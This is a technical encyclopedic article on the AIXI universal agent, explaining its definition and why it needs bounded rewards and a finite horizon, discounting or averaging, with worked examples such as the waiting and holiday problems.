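# Bounded rewards, horizons and discounting in AIXI and universal agents

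## Agents, environments and the definition of AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, which learns from numerical rewards how to act. It describes how such an agent would choose its actions if it had unlimited computing power and knew nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could generate them. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, under the name AIξ. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the probability distribution that the agent uses in place of the true, unknown one.

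No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so nobody can run it. Scaled-down approximations can be run, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a single such agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The full model serves mainly as a theoretical reference point. By construction, it maximises the universal intelligence score, which rates agents by their rewards across all computable environments. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still take the theory around it as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

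AIXI aims to maximize its total reward. This aim has a clear meaning only if the total is a definite, finite number, so the definition limits both the size of each reward and the number of rewards that count.

### The cycle of action and percept

The agent and the environment interact in time steps. At step t, the agent performs an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ, such as a camera image or the position on a chessboard, and a numerical reward rₜ. The *history* h is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that maps the history to an action, or to a probability for each action. An *environment* is a rule that maps the history and the agent's latest action to a probability for each possible next percept.

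In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) describes the agent and the environment as two machines joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, the environment writes its percepts on the other, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot read. Because of the order of writing, the percept at step t may depend on everything up to and including aₜ, but not on the agent's later actions. The reward arrives through the same channel as the observation, so the agent has no access to the process that generates it. Hutter expected that people would often provide the reward, giving it for what they wanted done.

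This set-up is more general than that of most reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume a manageable set of states that the agent visits repeatedly. Here the whole history serves as the state, so no state recurs. Hutter had in mind percepts and actions of about 2^16 bits and a lifetime of about 2^32 steps. That is far too short for the agent to meet every possible percept or to benefit from exact repetitions, so it has to generalise from what it has seen.

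An agent that knew the true environment, usually written μ, would have nothing to learn. If μ were computable and there were finitely many actions, percepts and steps, the agent could find the best policy by working through every possible continuation. Hutter calls this informed agent AIμ and describes it as ordinary decision theory in a new notation. AIXI plans in the same way but uses a mixture of candidate environments in place of μ.

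### Computable environments and the universal mixture

A deterministic environment is *computable* if some program produces each percept from the history and the latest action. A probabilistic one is computable if a program can calculate the percept probabilities to any accuracy. AIXI assumes only that its environment is computable, and does not require stationarity or recurring states. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an environment containing another AIXI agent does not meet this assumption, because AIXI's behaviour is not computable.

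The model weighs the candidates by their *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a typical record of a million coin tosses needs a program about as long as the record itself. Switching to a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program computes K exactly, but one can approach it from above by finding ever shorter descriptions.

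The *universal mixture* ξ is the sum of all environments ν in the class, each with weight 2^(−K(ν)):

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's initial weight, so an environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but every environment in the class keeps some weight until the evidence rules it out. After each percept, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of each environment ν, multiplying it by the probability that ν assigned to the percept and dividing by the probability that ξ assigned to it.

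Ray Solomonoff, who devised the corresponding mixture for pure prediction, proved that it works well when there are no actions to choose. For binary sequences, the expected squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all time, total at most about 0.35 · K(μ), apart from a constant. An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the predictions converge. A similar result holds for the percepts that follow the actions an agent actually takes. Hutter warns that this is not enough to make AIXI's behaviour converge to that of the informed agent, because accurate predictions about the actions taken do not establish what would have happened after other actions.

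The members of the class are *semimeasures*, which satisfy weaker conditions than probability distributions. In a proper distribution, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 1. A semimeasure σ only has to give the empty sequence a probability of at most 1 and give every sequence h a probability σ(h) that is at least the sum of σ(hx) over all next symbols x. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs halt and others run forever without printing another symbol. For example, suppose a program tosses a coin and prints percept A on heads. On tails it tosses again, printing percept B on heads and entering an endless loop on tails. Then A has probability 1/2, B has probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is not assigned to any percept.

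Any list of programs that a machine can generate and that covers every computable environment has to include programs that stall, because no general procedure can decide whether a program will ever print its next symbol. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends at that point, which suggests a comparison with the agent's death. The mixture ξ is also missing probability because some of its members are, and its prior weights may themselves add up to less than 1. Hutter regards the deficit as acceptable, or correctable by rescaling.

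### The action rule

Let m be the *lifetime*, a fixed last time step after which rewards do not count. Given history h, AIXI chooses at step t

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

where the bracket after each "max" or Σ names the action or percept over which it runs. The expression is easiest to read from the right.

The factor ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ) is the mixture's probability for one complete string of future percepts if the agent performs the actions aₜ to aₘ. It reflects everything the agent has learned from h, because the history has shifted the weights of the environments. The square bracket holds the total reward along that string over all the remaining steps, because the next reward alone can be a useless guide. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a series of chess games and gets a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between.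 If it looked only one step ahead, it would have no reason to prefer any opening move to another.

The alternating sums and maxima come next. The innermost sum averages over the last percept. The maximum to its left picks the best last action, given all the percepts received by then, and the calculation works back in this way to the present. Each maximum over a later action stands to the right of the sums over earlier percepts, so the agent can plan to make that action depend on those percepts. If all the maxima were moved to the front, the agent would have to commit now to a sequence of actions that couldn't depend on what it later observed.

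The outermost "arg max" returns the action that achieves the highest value. The agent performs this one action, adds the percept it receives to the history and repeats the calculation at step t+1.

For a finite m, the tree of possibilities is finite, though it grows quickly. With two actions and two percepts per step, it has 4^10, or about a million, branches after ten steps. AIXI is uncomputable because of ξ, not because of the tree. A program can approximate ξ from below, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is.

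Hutter also gives an equivalent form of the rule that shows the learning more directly. The agent considers all deterministic programs q that would have produced the percepts in h in response to the actions in h, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and takes the first action of the policy with the highest weighted total reward. It learns by discarding the programs that are inconsistent with the latest percept. The weights of the remaining programs add up to less than 1, but rescaling them would multiply the value of every action by the same constant, so it would not change the choice.

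### A two-step example

Suppose the mixture contains only two environments, a barren one with weight 3/4 and a rich one with weight 1/4. The agent has two actions. *Safe* gives a reward of 1/2 in both environments. *Risky* gives a reward of 0 in the barren environment and 1 in the rich one. The percept is only the reward, and the lifetime is two steps.

If the agent starts with *risky*, its expected first reward is 3/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 = 1/4. The first percept also reveals which environment the agent is in. After a reward of 1, the best second action is *risky*, which gives 1 again, and after a reward of 0 it is *safe*, which gives 1/2. The expected second reward is then 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 1/2 = 5/8, so the best plan that starts with *risky* has a total expected reward of 7/8. If the agent starts with *safe*, it gets 1/2 and learns nothing about the environment, so the weights stay at 3/4 and 1/4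 and the best second action is *safe* again. The table lists all six plans.

| First action | Second action | Expected first reward | Expected second reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Safe | Risky | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Risky | Risky after a 1, safe after a 0 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| Risky | Safe in either case | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Risky | Risky in either case | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
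| Risky | Safe after a 1, risky after a 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The agent plays *safe* twice. Among the plans that begin with *risky*, the best is one in which the second action depends on the first percept, and it beats both fixed sequences. If the maxima were at the front of the formula, the agent would not have considered this plan.

### Where the two bounds enter

The two quantities that need a bound in the sum [rₜ + … + rₘ] are the range of each reward r and the number of steps. In versions of the model that discount later rewards, the second quantity is instead the weight of each step.

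In the example, changing the reward range or the lifetime can change the agent's choice even when its beliefs stay the same. If the risky action gave a reward of 2 in the rich environment, the best plan that begins with *risky* would be worth 1/2 + 7/8 = 11/8, and the agent would choose it. Now suppose the reward is still 1 but the lifetime is longer. Choosing the safe action throughout is worth m/2, while one risky trial followed by the best response is worth 1/4 + 5/8 · (m − 1). Both are worth 3/2 at three steps. At four steps the trial is worth 17/8 and the safe plan 2, and the difference grows with every further step.

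Hutter explicitly assumes that the agent has finitely many actions and possible percepts, that each reward lies between 0 and a maximum r_max, and that the horizon is finite. He recognised the horizon as a difficulty from the beginning. The abstract of his first paper in 2000 describes a "parameterless" theory but also lists "the horizon problem" among its topics. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter account from the same year, says the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model is the choice of the lifespan m, or of a horizon that changes from cycle to cycle. It leaves open whether that choice matters little, so long as m is large and simple to describe (the suggested value is 2^(2^16)), or will prove a central topic for any universal agent that plans. Hutter repeated the passage almost word for word in the 2007 text.

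In recent work, Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues replace the lifetime with a discount. They take rewards from a finite subset of the interval from 0 to 1 and let the agent plan over an infinite future. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and scale the sum by 1 − γ so that values also lie between 0 and 1. Their definition of AIXI has the agent plan "for some discount γ", which must be specified separately from the universal machine that determines the prior over environments.

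## Why each reward must lie in a fixed interval

AIXI ranks actions by their expected reward, which is a weighted sum over infinitely many environments. Such a sum can be infinite even if every term is finite, and AIXI's would be infinite if rewards had no common upper limit.

The agent gives positive weight to every computable environment, including those with enormous rewards. More complex environments get less weight, but a short program can print a very large number, so even a simple environment can give a huge reward. Rewards can therefore grow faster than the weights fall. The expected reward of every action is then infinite or undefined, so the "arg max" in AIXI's rule cannot be used to find the best action.

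### A sum that diverges

Let environment n pay a reward of n at the first step, whatever the agent does, and nothing afterwards. A program for this environment needs the number n and a fixed set of instructions, so its complexity exceeds K(n) by at most a constant. Hutter lists the standard bound on K(n): apart from a constant, it is at most log n + 2 log log n, with logarithms to base 2. The first term covers the binary digits of n, and the second covers the information about where those digits end. The weight of environment n is therefore at least

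c / (n · (log n)²)

for some positive constant c and every n from 2 upwards. Multiplying by the reward n gives a contribution to the expected reward of at least c/(log n)².

These contributions shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. Each of the terms from 2 to N is at least c/(log N)², so their sum is at least c · (N − 1)/(log N)², which grows without limit as N increases, however small c is. This lower bound is about 10c for N = 2^10, 2,600c for N = 2^20, and 1.2 million c for N = 2^30.

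Each environment in this example has bounded rewards, since environment n never gives a reward greater than n. A separate bound for each environment is therefore not enough, and the same bound has to hold for all of them.

Large rewards with short descriptions contribute even more to the expected reward. The number 2^j has about the same complexity as j, because a fixed program can compute one from the other. The environment that pays 2^j therefore has a weight of at least c / (j · (log j)²) for some constant c, and its contribution, the weight times 2^j, grows with j. At j = 100 the contribution is at least about 3 × 10^26 · c.

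Making the agent's utility grow more slowly than the payment doesn't help either. Suppose the agent valued a payment of n at only log log n. The environment that pays 2^(2^j) would then be worth j, at a weight of at least a constant over j · (log j)², so the sum would diverge as before. Discounting has no effect on this example because every reward arrives at the first step. Experience doesn't help because, for any finite history, each environment has a variant that reproduces the history and then pays n. Reproducing the history adds a fixed number of bits, which changes only the constant c.

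Subtracting one action's sum from the other's does not give a way to compare them. The environments that ignore the agent's choice cancel, but the class also contains environments that give reward n only after the first action, and others that give reward n only after the second. These make the difference infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

### De Blanc's theorem

The worked sum uses one weighting and one family of environments. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result in a setting simpler than AIXI's. The environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, has seen their outputs, and is considering an untried input k. A utility function U, defined on the outputs, takes the place of reward. The theorem has three conditions:

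- The agent's hypotheses include every total computable function that agrees with the outputs seen so far. ("Total" means that the function gives an output for every input.) Other functions may also be among the hypotheses.
- Each of these computable functions has a positive probability, and a computable function of its program's position in a standard list provides a positive lower bound on that probability. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
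- The absolute value of U is everywhere at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the sum of p(f) · U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f does not converge for any untried input k. If the utility function is bounded, the sum always converges. Therefore, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Weights of the form 2^(−K) meet the second condition even though K is uncomputable. The function computed by the nth program has complexity at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant, so its weight is at least c / (n · (log n)²) for some constant c > 0, and this lower bound is computable.

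The proof uses a function B(x), the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on input k, ignoring those that never halt. De Blanc shows that B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. Otherwise some computable function F would be larger than B everywhere, and one could write a program that finds its own position p in the list and outputs F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F is larger than B everywhere.

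Next, for each j, we turn the program among the first j that outputs B(j) into a hypothesis. The hypothesis reproduces the known outputs on the inputs already tried, and on any other input it runs the program and searches for an output whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. This construction is mechanical, so the hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j) for some computable function q. Since B(j) exceeds q(j) infinitely often, infinitely many terms of the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

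The 2007 theorem concerns a single question to the environment. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended it to repeated interaction, with a utility function defined on whole infinite sequences of percepts. Suppose that, for any number, some finite beginning of a sequence guarantees a utility above that number, and that a program can establish such guarantees. Then every policy's expected utility is either plus infinity or undefined. If losses are unbounded in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The environments in the proof produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, so no policy can avoid them.

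Neither theorem applies to a utility that depends on something other than the agent's percepts. De Blanc calls the restriction to percepts perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The theorems also leave out some uncomputable utilities. His example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which he says is unbounded but has a finite expectation. This is true for his illustrative prior, which gives the ith program a weight proportional to 2^(−i), but not for weights of the form 2^(−K). With those weights, the environment that outputs n and then only zeros contributes at least c/(n · log n) to the expectation, for some constant c > 0, and the sum of these terms over n diverges.

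### What a common bound provides

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an environment of weight w can contribute at most w to the expected reward at any step. The weights add up to at most 1, so the sum of these contributions converges for every action. The bound also makes approximation possible, because leaving out environments with a total weight of 0.001 changes the expected reward of a step by at most 0.001.

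Hutter points out that a finite set of percepts is enough for the expectations to exist, because it contains only finitely many rewards, one of which must be the largest. He also bounds the rewards because some results need both conditions. The separate bound is essential if a percept can contain a number of any length.

Bounded rewards also give values a common scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the value of a policy at step t as its expected discounted reward from then on, divided by Γₜ, the sum of the discount weights from step t on. This makes the value a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. A value of 0.8 means 80 per cent of the highest conceivable value, whether the agent is at step 10 or step 10,000 and whatever environment it is in.

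The bound also limits the influence of the distant future. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes that the rewards from h steps ahead onwards can contribute at most Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ to the value at step t. If each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.95, this limit is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, for h = 100. Two policies that yield the same rewards for the next hundred steps therefore differ in value by at most 0.006. Without a bound, a large enough reward after the hundredth step could reverse the ranking of any two policies.

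The interval may change from step to step if the changes are fixed in advance and apply to every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) mentions the option of requiring the nth reward to lie between −2^(−n) and 2^(−n), which builds a discount into the bound.

### Rescaling to the unit interval

The endpoints 0 and 1 are a convention. If rewards lie between a and b, replacing each reward r by (r − a)/(b − a) moves them into the unit interval. Hutter notes that values change by the same formula, so a policy with value V now has value (V − a)/(b − a).

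The new reward equals r/(b − a) − a/(b − a). Dividing by the positive number b − a scales every policy's value by the same factor. Subtracting the constant a/(b − a) then shifts every value by the same amount, as long as the probabilities and the normalised discount weights each add up to 1. The order of the policies therefore stays the same. For example, if rewards range from −10 to 30, policies with values of 5 and 12 have new values of 0.375 and 0.55.

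Leike states that each environment must be a true probability measure for the best policy to stay the same when a constant is added to every reward. In a semimeasure, the constant counts only while percepts keep arriving, so adding it can change which policy is best.

Only a nonlinear formula can fit an unbounded reward scale into the unit interval, and it changes the agent's preferences. Suppose each reward r becomes r/(1 + r), and the agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble has the higher expected reward on the original scale, 1.5 against 1, but the lower one on the new scale, 0.375 against 0.5.

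### Giving up a premise

The divergence argument fails if the class of environments is smaller, if the weights fall faster, or if expected rewards need not be real numbers.

A finite class of environments would avoid the problem, since a finite sum of finite rewards is finite. *Universal intelligence* scores can also use a restricted class, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) observes. But AIXI would lose its generality, because an excluded environment has a weight of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the agent sees. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adopts a milder restriction, keeping only the environments in which every agent's value is defined. That alone would not be enough here, because every environment in the worked sum meets this condition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, instead restrict the rewards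 to rational numbers between 0 and 1.

De Blanc's theorem applies to any prior with a positive computable lower bound, so giving complex environments less weight would escape it only if the weights fell too fast for any positive computable function to bound them from below. A *speed prior* favours programs that run quickly as well as short ones, and Leike describes one version as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior. The worked sum would still diverge if each program's weight were divided by its running time. Writing n in binary takes only about log n steps, so the contributions would still be at least a constant over (log n)³.

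One could also divide each environment's weight by the largest reward it can give. Only the product of weight and reward enters the action rule, so the agent would choose exactly as if each environment's rewards had been divided by their maximum and the weights left unchanged. This is equivalent to bounding the rewards, and it has the odd result that the agent assigns a lower weight to an environment because its maximum reward is large.

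Decision theorists have tried to handle infinite expectations by changing the number system. The standard test case is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^k with probability 2^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible payment contributes 1 to the expectation, so the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives such gambles exact infinite values using *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small quantities. If ω is a fixed infinite number, the gamble is worth log₂ ω, and a chance p of playing it is worth p · log₂ ω. A one-half chance of playing is therefore worth half as much as the gamble, whereas both are infinite in ordinary arithmetic.

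The hyperreal theory violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. In the hyperreal theory, any positive real chance of receiving ω is better than the St Petersburg gamble.

Robert Aumann's argument for bounded utilities also depends on small probabilities. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises it, if utilities were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would make the gamble preferable to a long and happy life. The paper replies that this is no objection to infinite utilities, because the long and happy life can itself have infinite utility, perhaps the highest of all, and then no such prize exists. This reply restores a maximum utility, so it gives little support to rewards without an upper limit.

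### The Archimedean objection

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that real-valued rewards, whatever their size, are too restrictive for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The real numbers have the *Archimedean property*, which means that enough steps of a fixed positive size will take you past any number. Alexander extends this idea to things that are not numbers, requiring only a relation "significantly less than". A collection is non-Archimedean if it contains an infinite sequence in which each item is significantly less than the next, and an item that no member of the sequence significantly exceeds.

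He calls a real-valued measure of such a collection accurate if there is a fixed gap r > 0 such that one item is significantly less than another exactly when its number is lower by at least r. A non-Archimedean collection has no accurate measure, because each step along the sequence would raise the number by at least r, so the numbers would eventually exceed the number for y by more than r.

Alexander's first example is an agent that composes songs and receives applause in proportion to their beauty. There might be an endless sequence of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. His second is a surgical robot with an endless sequence of possible mistakes, each significantly worse than the last but still significantly better than killing the patient. A critic can deny that beauty or medical harm has this structure,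 so Alexander also gives a mathematical example. It starts with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and repeatedly adds the statement that the theory so far is consistent. Each theory is significantly stronger than the one before, and Peano arithmetic plus the statement that all these theories combined are consistent is significantly stronger than each of them.

He argues that an AGI should be able to attempt the task of writing strong theories. Real-valued rewards would misrepresent this task, so he concludes that reinforcement learning with such rewards will probably not lead to AGI. He considers the objection that no program can judge the strength of a theory, and answers that the agent could be required to supply a consistency proof in standard set theory. He also defends the task against the charge that it is contrived, since proofs about what programs can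 do often rely on contrived programs.

A fixed interval tightens the restriction. Unbounded real numbers can represent an endless sequence of significant steps, as long as nothing has to lie above the whole sequence. Between 0 and 1, only 101 levels fit if adjacent levels must be at least 0.01 apart.

Bounded rewards can still put the songs in the right order if the gaps between them can shrink. For example, the songs could receive rewards of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the best song a reward of 1. The right order is enough if the agent knows what each action will produce. But Alexander notes that the differences shrink towards zero, so small measurement errors eventually dominate them. The shrinking differences also distort choices under risk. The agent would refuse to move from the 20th song to the 21st if doing so carried a one-in-a-million risk of a reward of 0, although that step is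 supposed to be as significant as any other.

Alexander also considers the reply that a very large finite reward can stand in for an infinite one. Suppose that a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of 2, and otherwise nothing. Pressing blue is always worthwhile in the long run. If ω is replaced with 1,000,000, however, the next blue reward after press 2^20 is 1,048,576 presses away, so the red button gives more reward per press and the agent switches to it. The designer could make the blue reward double along with the waiting time, but the rewards would then exceed any fixed bound. Alexander objects that this encodes the correct behaviour in the rewards, which is possible only because the designer already understands the environment completely.

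The weakest step in his argument is the inference that if a task's possible solutions form a non-Archimedean order, the reward must reproduce that order. An agent can work on such a task, and even understand the order, without receiving a reward that reproduces all of it. For example, a mathematician can try to write a strong theory for a prize of fixed size. The argument has more force when the designer wants the agent's own preferences to follow such an order, as in the surgical case.

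One of Alexander's remedies is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives no numerical reward and instead learns which of two actions or sequences of actions is better. The other is a richer number system. *Formal Laurent series* are sums of powers of an infinitely small quantity ε, and they include infinite numbers such as 1/ε and 1/ε². They could give the patient's death an infinitely negative reward. But the ordering of mathematical theories contains items that rank above an entire sequence like 1/ε, 1/ε², 1/ε³ and so on, and no Laurent series is that large. The hyperreal numbers do not have this limitation, but constructing them requires a mathematical object that nobody can specify explicitly, so he expects them to be useful only for proving theorems. He considers the *surreal numbers*, a still larger system, the most promising, though he hesitates to call them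 practical.

None of these number systems would fit easily into AIXI. Its mixture gives positive weight to environments in which a particular action leads to an infinite reward, and any positive real probability of an infinite reward outweighs every finite reward. Finite rewards would therefore affect the agent's choice between two actions only if the infinite parts of the actions' values were equal.

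## Why bounded rewards still need a finite total: lifetimes, moving horizons and averages

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward of each step is finite, but an agent that never stops collects infinitely many rewards. Suppose one policy earns 0.1 a step and another earns 0.9. After 1,000 steps their totals are 100 and 900, but over an unlimited future both totals are infinite, so an agent that compared only the totals would rate them as equally good.

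*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for such agents, notes that the sum of future rewards generally diverges and gives two substitutes, average reward and discounted reward. AIXI's original definition instead uses a finite lifetime m. Hutter says he kept m finite mainly because the limit as m grows might not exist, not to make the best policy computable.

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) that if the agent can reach a goal with certainty, the total reward can be finite without any change to the objective. AIXI cannot rely on this, because its class of environments includes some that give a reward of 0.9 at every step.

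Without discounting, the agent can add up rewards to a fixed last step, let that step go to infinity, add up rewards over a fixed number of steps from the present, or compare long-run average rewards. A small example of Hutter's shows how these objectives differ.

### The waiting example

The agent has two actions, a and b. Action a gives no reward. The first time the agent chooses b, at step k, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k and nothing afterwards. This reward is 1/2 at step 2, 9/10 at step 10 and 99/100 at step 100. The agent knows all this, so it only has to decide when to choose b.

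The total reward never exceeds 1, but the agent can always get more by waiting one more step before choosing b. Choosing a for n steps and then b gives n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows, but choosing a forever gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the same example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* to show that an undiscounted agent may have no optimal policy.

### A fixed lifetime

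With a lifetime of m steps, the best time to choose b is step m, which gives a reward of (m − 1)/m. This is the right answer if the agent stops at step m and only the total reward matters. The agent also has no reason to change its plan, because the last step that counts is fixed.

A fixed lifetime suits tasks with a known end. Hutter considers a game of n rounds in which the only feedback is the result at the end. Against a perfect opponent, an informed agent with a lifetime of n plays the *minimax* strategy, picking the move with the best guaranteed outcome.

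In many other cases nobody knows the lifetime in advance. Hutter observes that people often decide how long to run a system by looking at the quality of its output. The lifetime then depends on the behaviour it is supposed to determine. A wrong guess can also greatly reduce the agent's reward. In the waiting example, an agent that assumes a lifetime of 1,000 steps gets nothing if its owner switches it off after step 999, although it could have had 0.99 at step 100.

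Hutter also objects that early and late rewards count alike. Waiting from step 100 to step 1,000 adds only 0.009 to the reward, but the agent waits because it isn't penalized for the 900-step delay. A user would often prefer a good result sooner. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) add in *Time Consistent Discounting* that, since no reward counts after step m, one cannot study how well the agent does as the number of steps goes to infinity.

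### Letting the lifetime go to infinity

One way to avoid choosing a lifetime m is to let it grow to infinity. The best total reward may not converge, but Hutter found a limit for the agent's actions that always exists if there are finitely many of them. The action chosen at a given step may change as the lifetime increases, but at least one action must recur for arbitrarily large lifetimes. The immortal agent chooses such an action.

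In the waiting example, an agent at step k chooses action a whenever its lifetime is longer than k. As the lifetime grows, its policy therefore converges to that of the immortal agent, which chooses a at every step. This is the worst policy available because it earns nothing, while an agent with a long finite lifetime earns almost 1.

Hutter discusses this failure under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", though the immortal agent in his example never stops working. After s consecutive days of work, an agent can take s² days of holiday. It gets a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would yield only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, and in the limit it never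 takes a holiday.

The informed agent AIμ fails in the same way, so ignorance is not the cause. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the rule after some experimentation and then probably make the same mistake. A huge finite lifetime does not remove the practical difficulty either. With Hutter's suggested lifetime of 2^(2^16), the agent in the waiting example would choose b only after a number of steps with almost 20,000 digits.

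In defence of the limit, Hutter notes that the holiday example is unusual because its rewards depend on actions in the distant past. He conjectures that an infinite lifetime leads to correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments. He uses the term loosely for several conditions under which an agent might be expected to learn well.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

The agent can also count only the next h rewards at each step. It then needs no lifetime and has a much smaller tree of possibilities to search. Chess programs have often worked this way, searching a fixed number of moves ahead and roughly estimating how good the final position is.

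Take h = 2 in the waiting example. At step k the agent compares three plans:

- choosing b now, which pays (k − 1)/k
- choosing a now and b next, which pays k/(k + 1)
- choosing a twice, which pays 0

At step 3 these are worth 2/3, 3/4 and 0, so the agent chooses a and plans to choose b at step 4. But at step 4 it compares 3/4 for b now with 4/5 for b at step 5, and it puts b off again. This happens at every step, so the agent never chooses b and receives no reward.

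Longer horizons don't help, because the horizon moves forward with the agent. The most short-sighted agent, with h = 1, does better. It is indifferent at step 1, where both actions give a reward of 0, and if it happens to choose a there, it takes the reward of 1/2 at step 2. Estimating the value of the last position considered, as a chess program does, would not solve the problem either. An agent that has not yet chosen b can still get a reward of almost 1, so an accurate estimate would also favour waiting.

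Lattimore and Hutter describe the same outcome in a nearly identical environment, and call it the worst that can happen when an agent changes its plans. They add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

Hutter's analysis of repeated games helps to explain why. Suppose the agent plays a series of n-round games, and its moves in one game don't affect the next. Against a perfect opponent, the informed agent plays minimax for any horizon of at least n, because the horizon always reaches the end of the current game and postponing a win cannot improve later results. When the agent predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, a horizon of one step is enough, because each reward depends only on the current guess.

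The difficulty is knowing how long the horizon must be. Hutter remarks that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but certainly not for chess, and that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Exploration can also require a longer horizon. In the earlier choice between *safe* and *risky*, for example, trying *risky* first is the better plan only if the horizon covers at least four steps.

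### Long-run average reward

The average reward of a policy is its total reward over the first n steps divided by n, in the limit as n grows. The two policies at the beginning of this section have averages of 0.1 and 0.9, so this measure distinguishes them without a lifetime or a horizon.

In the waiting example, however, every policy has an average of 0, because a single reward of less than 1 is averaged over infinitely many steps. Choosing b at step 2, at step one million or never is therefore equally optimal. If choosing b at step k also gave a reward of (k − 1)/k at every later step, the average would be (k − 1)/k. The policies would no longer tie, but there would again be no best time to choose b.

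More generally, Hutter points out that no finite initial part of the reward sequence affects the average. A policy that earns nothing for a billion steps and then acts optimally can have the same average as one that acts optimally from the start. One response is to break ties by the extra reward that a policy collects early on. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, calls this *bias optimality*. The extra reward is measured by subtracting the long-run average from each reward and summing the differences. In the waiting example the average is 0, so the sum is the total reward, and waiting one more step is again always better. Hutter would accept an infinite sum, since it can still be ranked above the finite ones, but in general the sum may oscillate and have no limit.

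The average may not exist either. In one of Hutter's sequences, the agent receives a reward of 1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times and so on. The average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

Researchers usually rule out such cases by assuming a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and by restricting how the states connect. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes the common *unichain* assumption. For any fixed rule for choosing actions from states, the process must end up in the same group of states wherever it starts, and keep revisiting them. The long-run share of time spent in each state is then well defined. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) uses the weaker *weakly communicating* condition. The agent must be able to get from any state to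 any other, except for states that the process eventually leaves for good whatever the agent does. The best average reward is then the same from every starting state, and some fixed rule achieves it.

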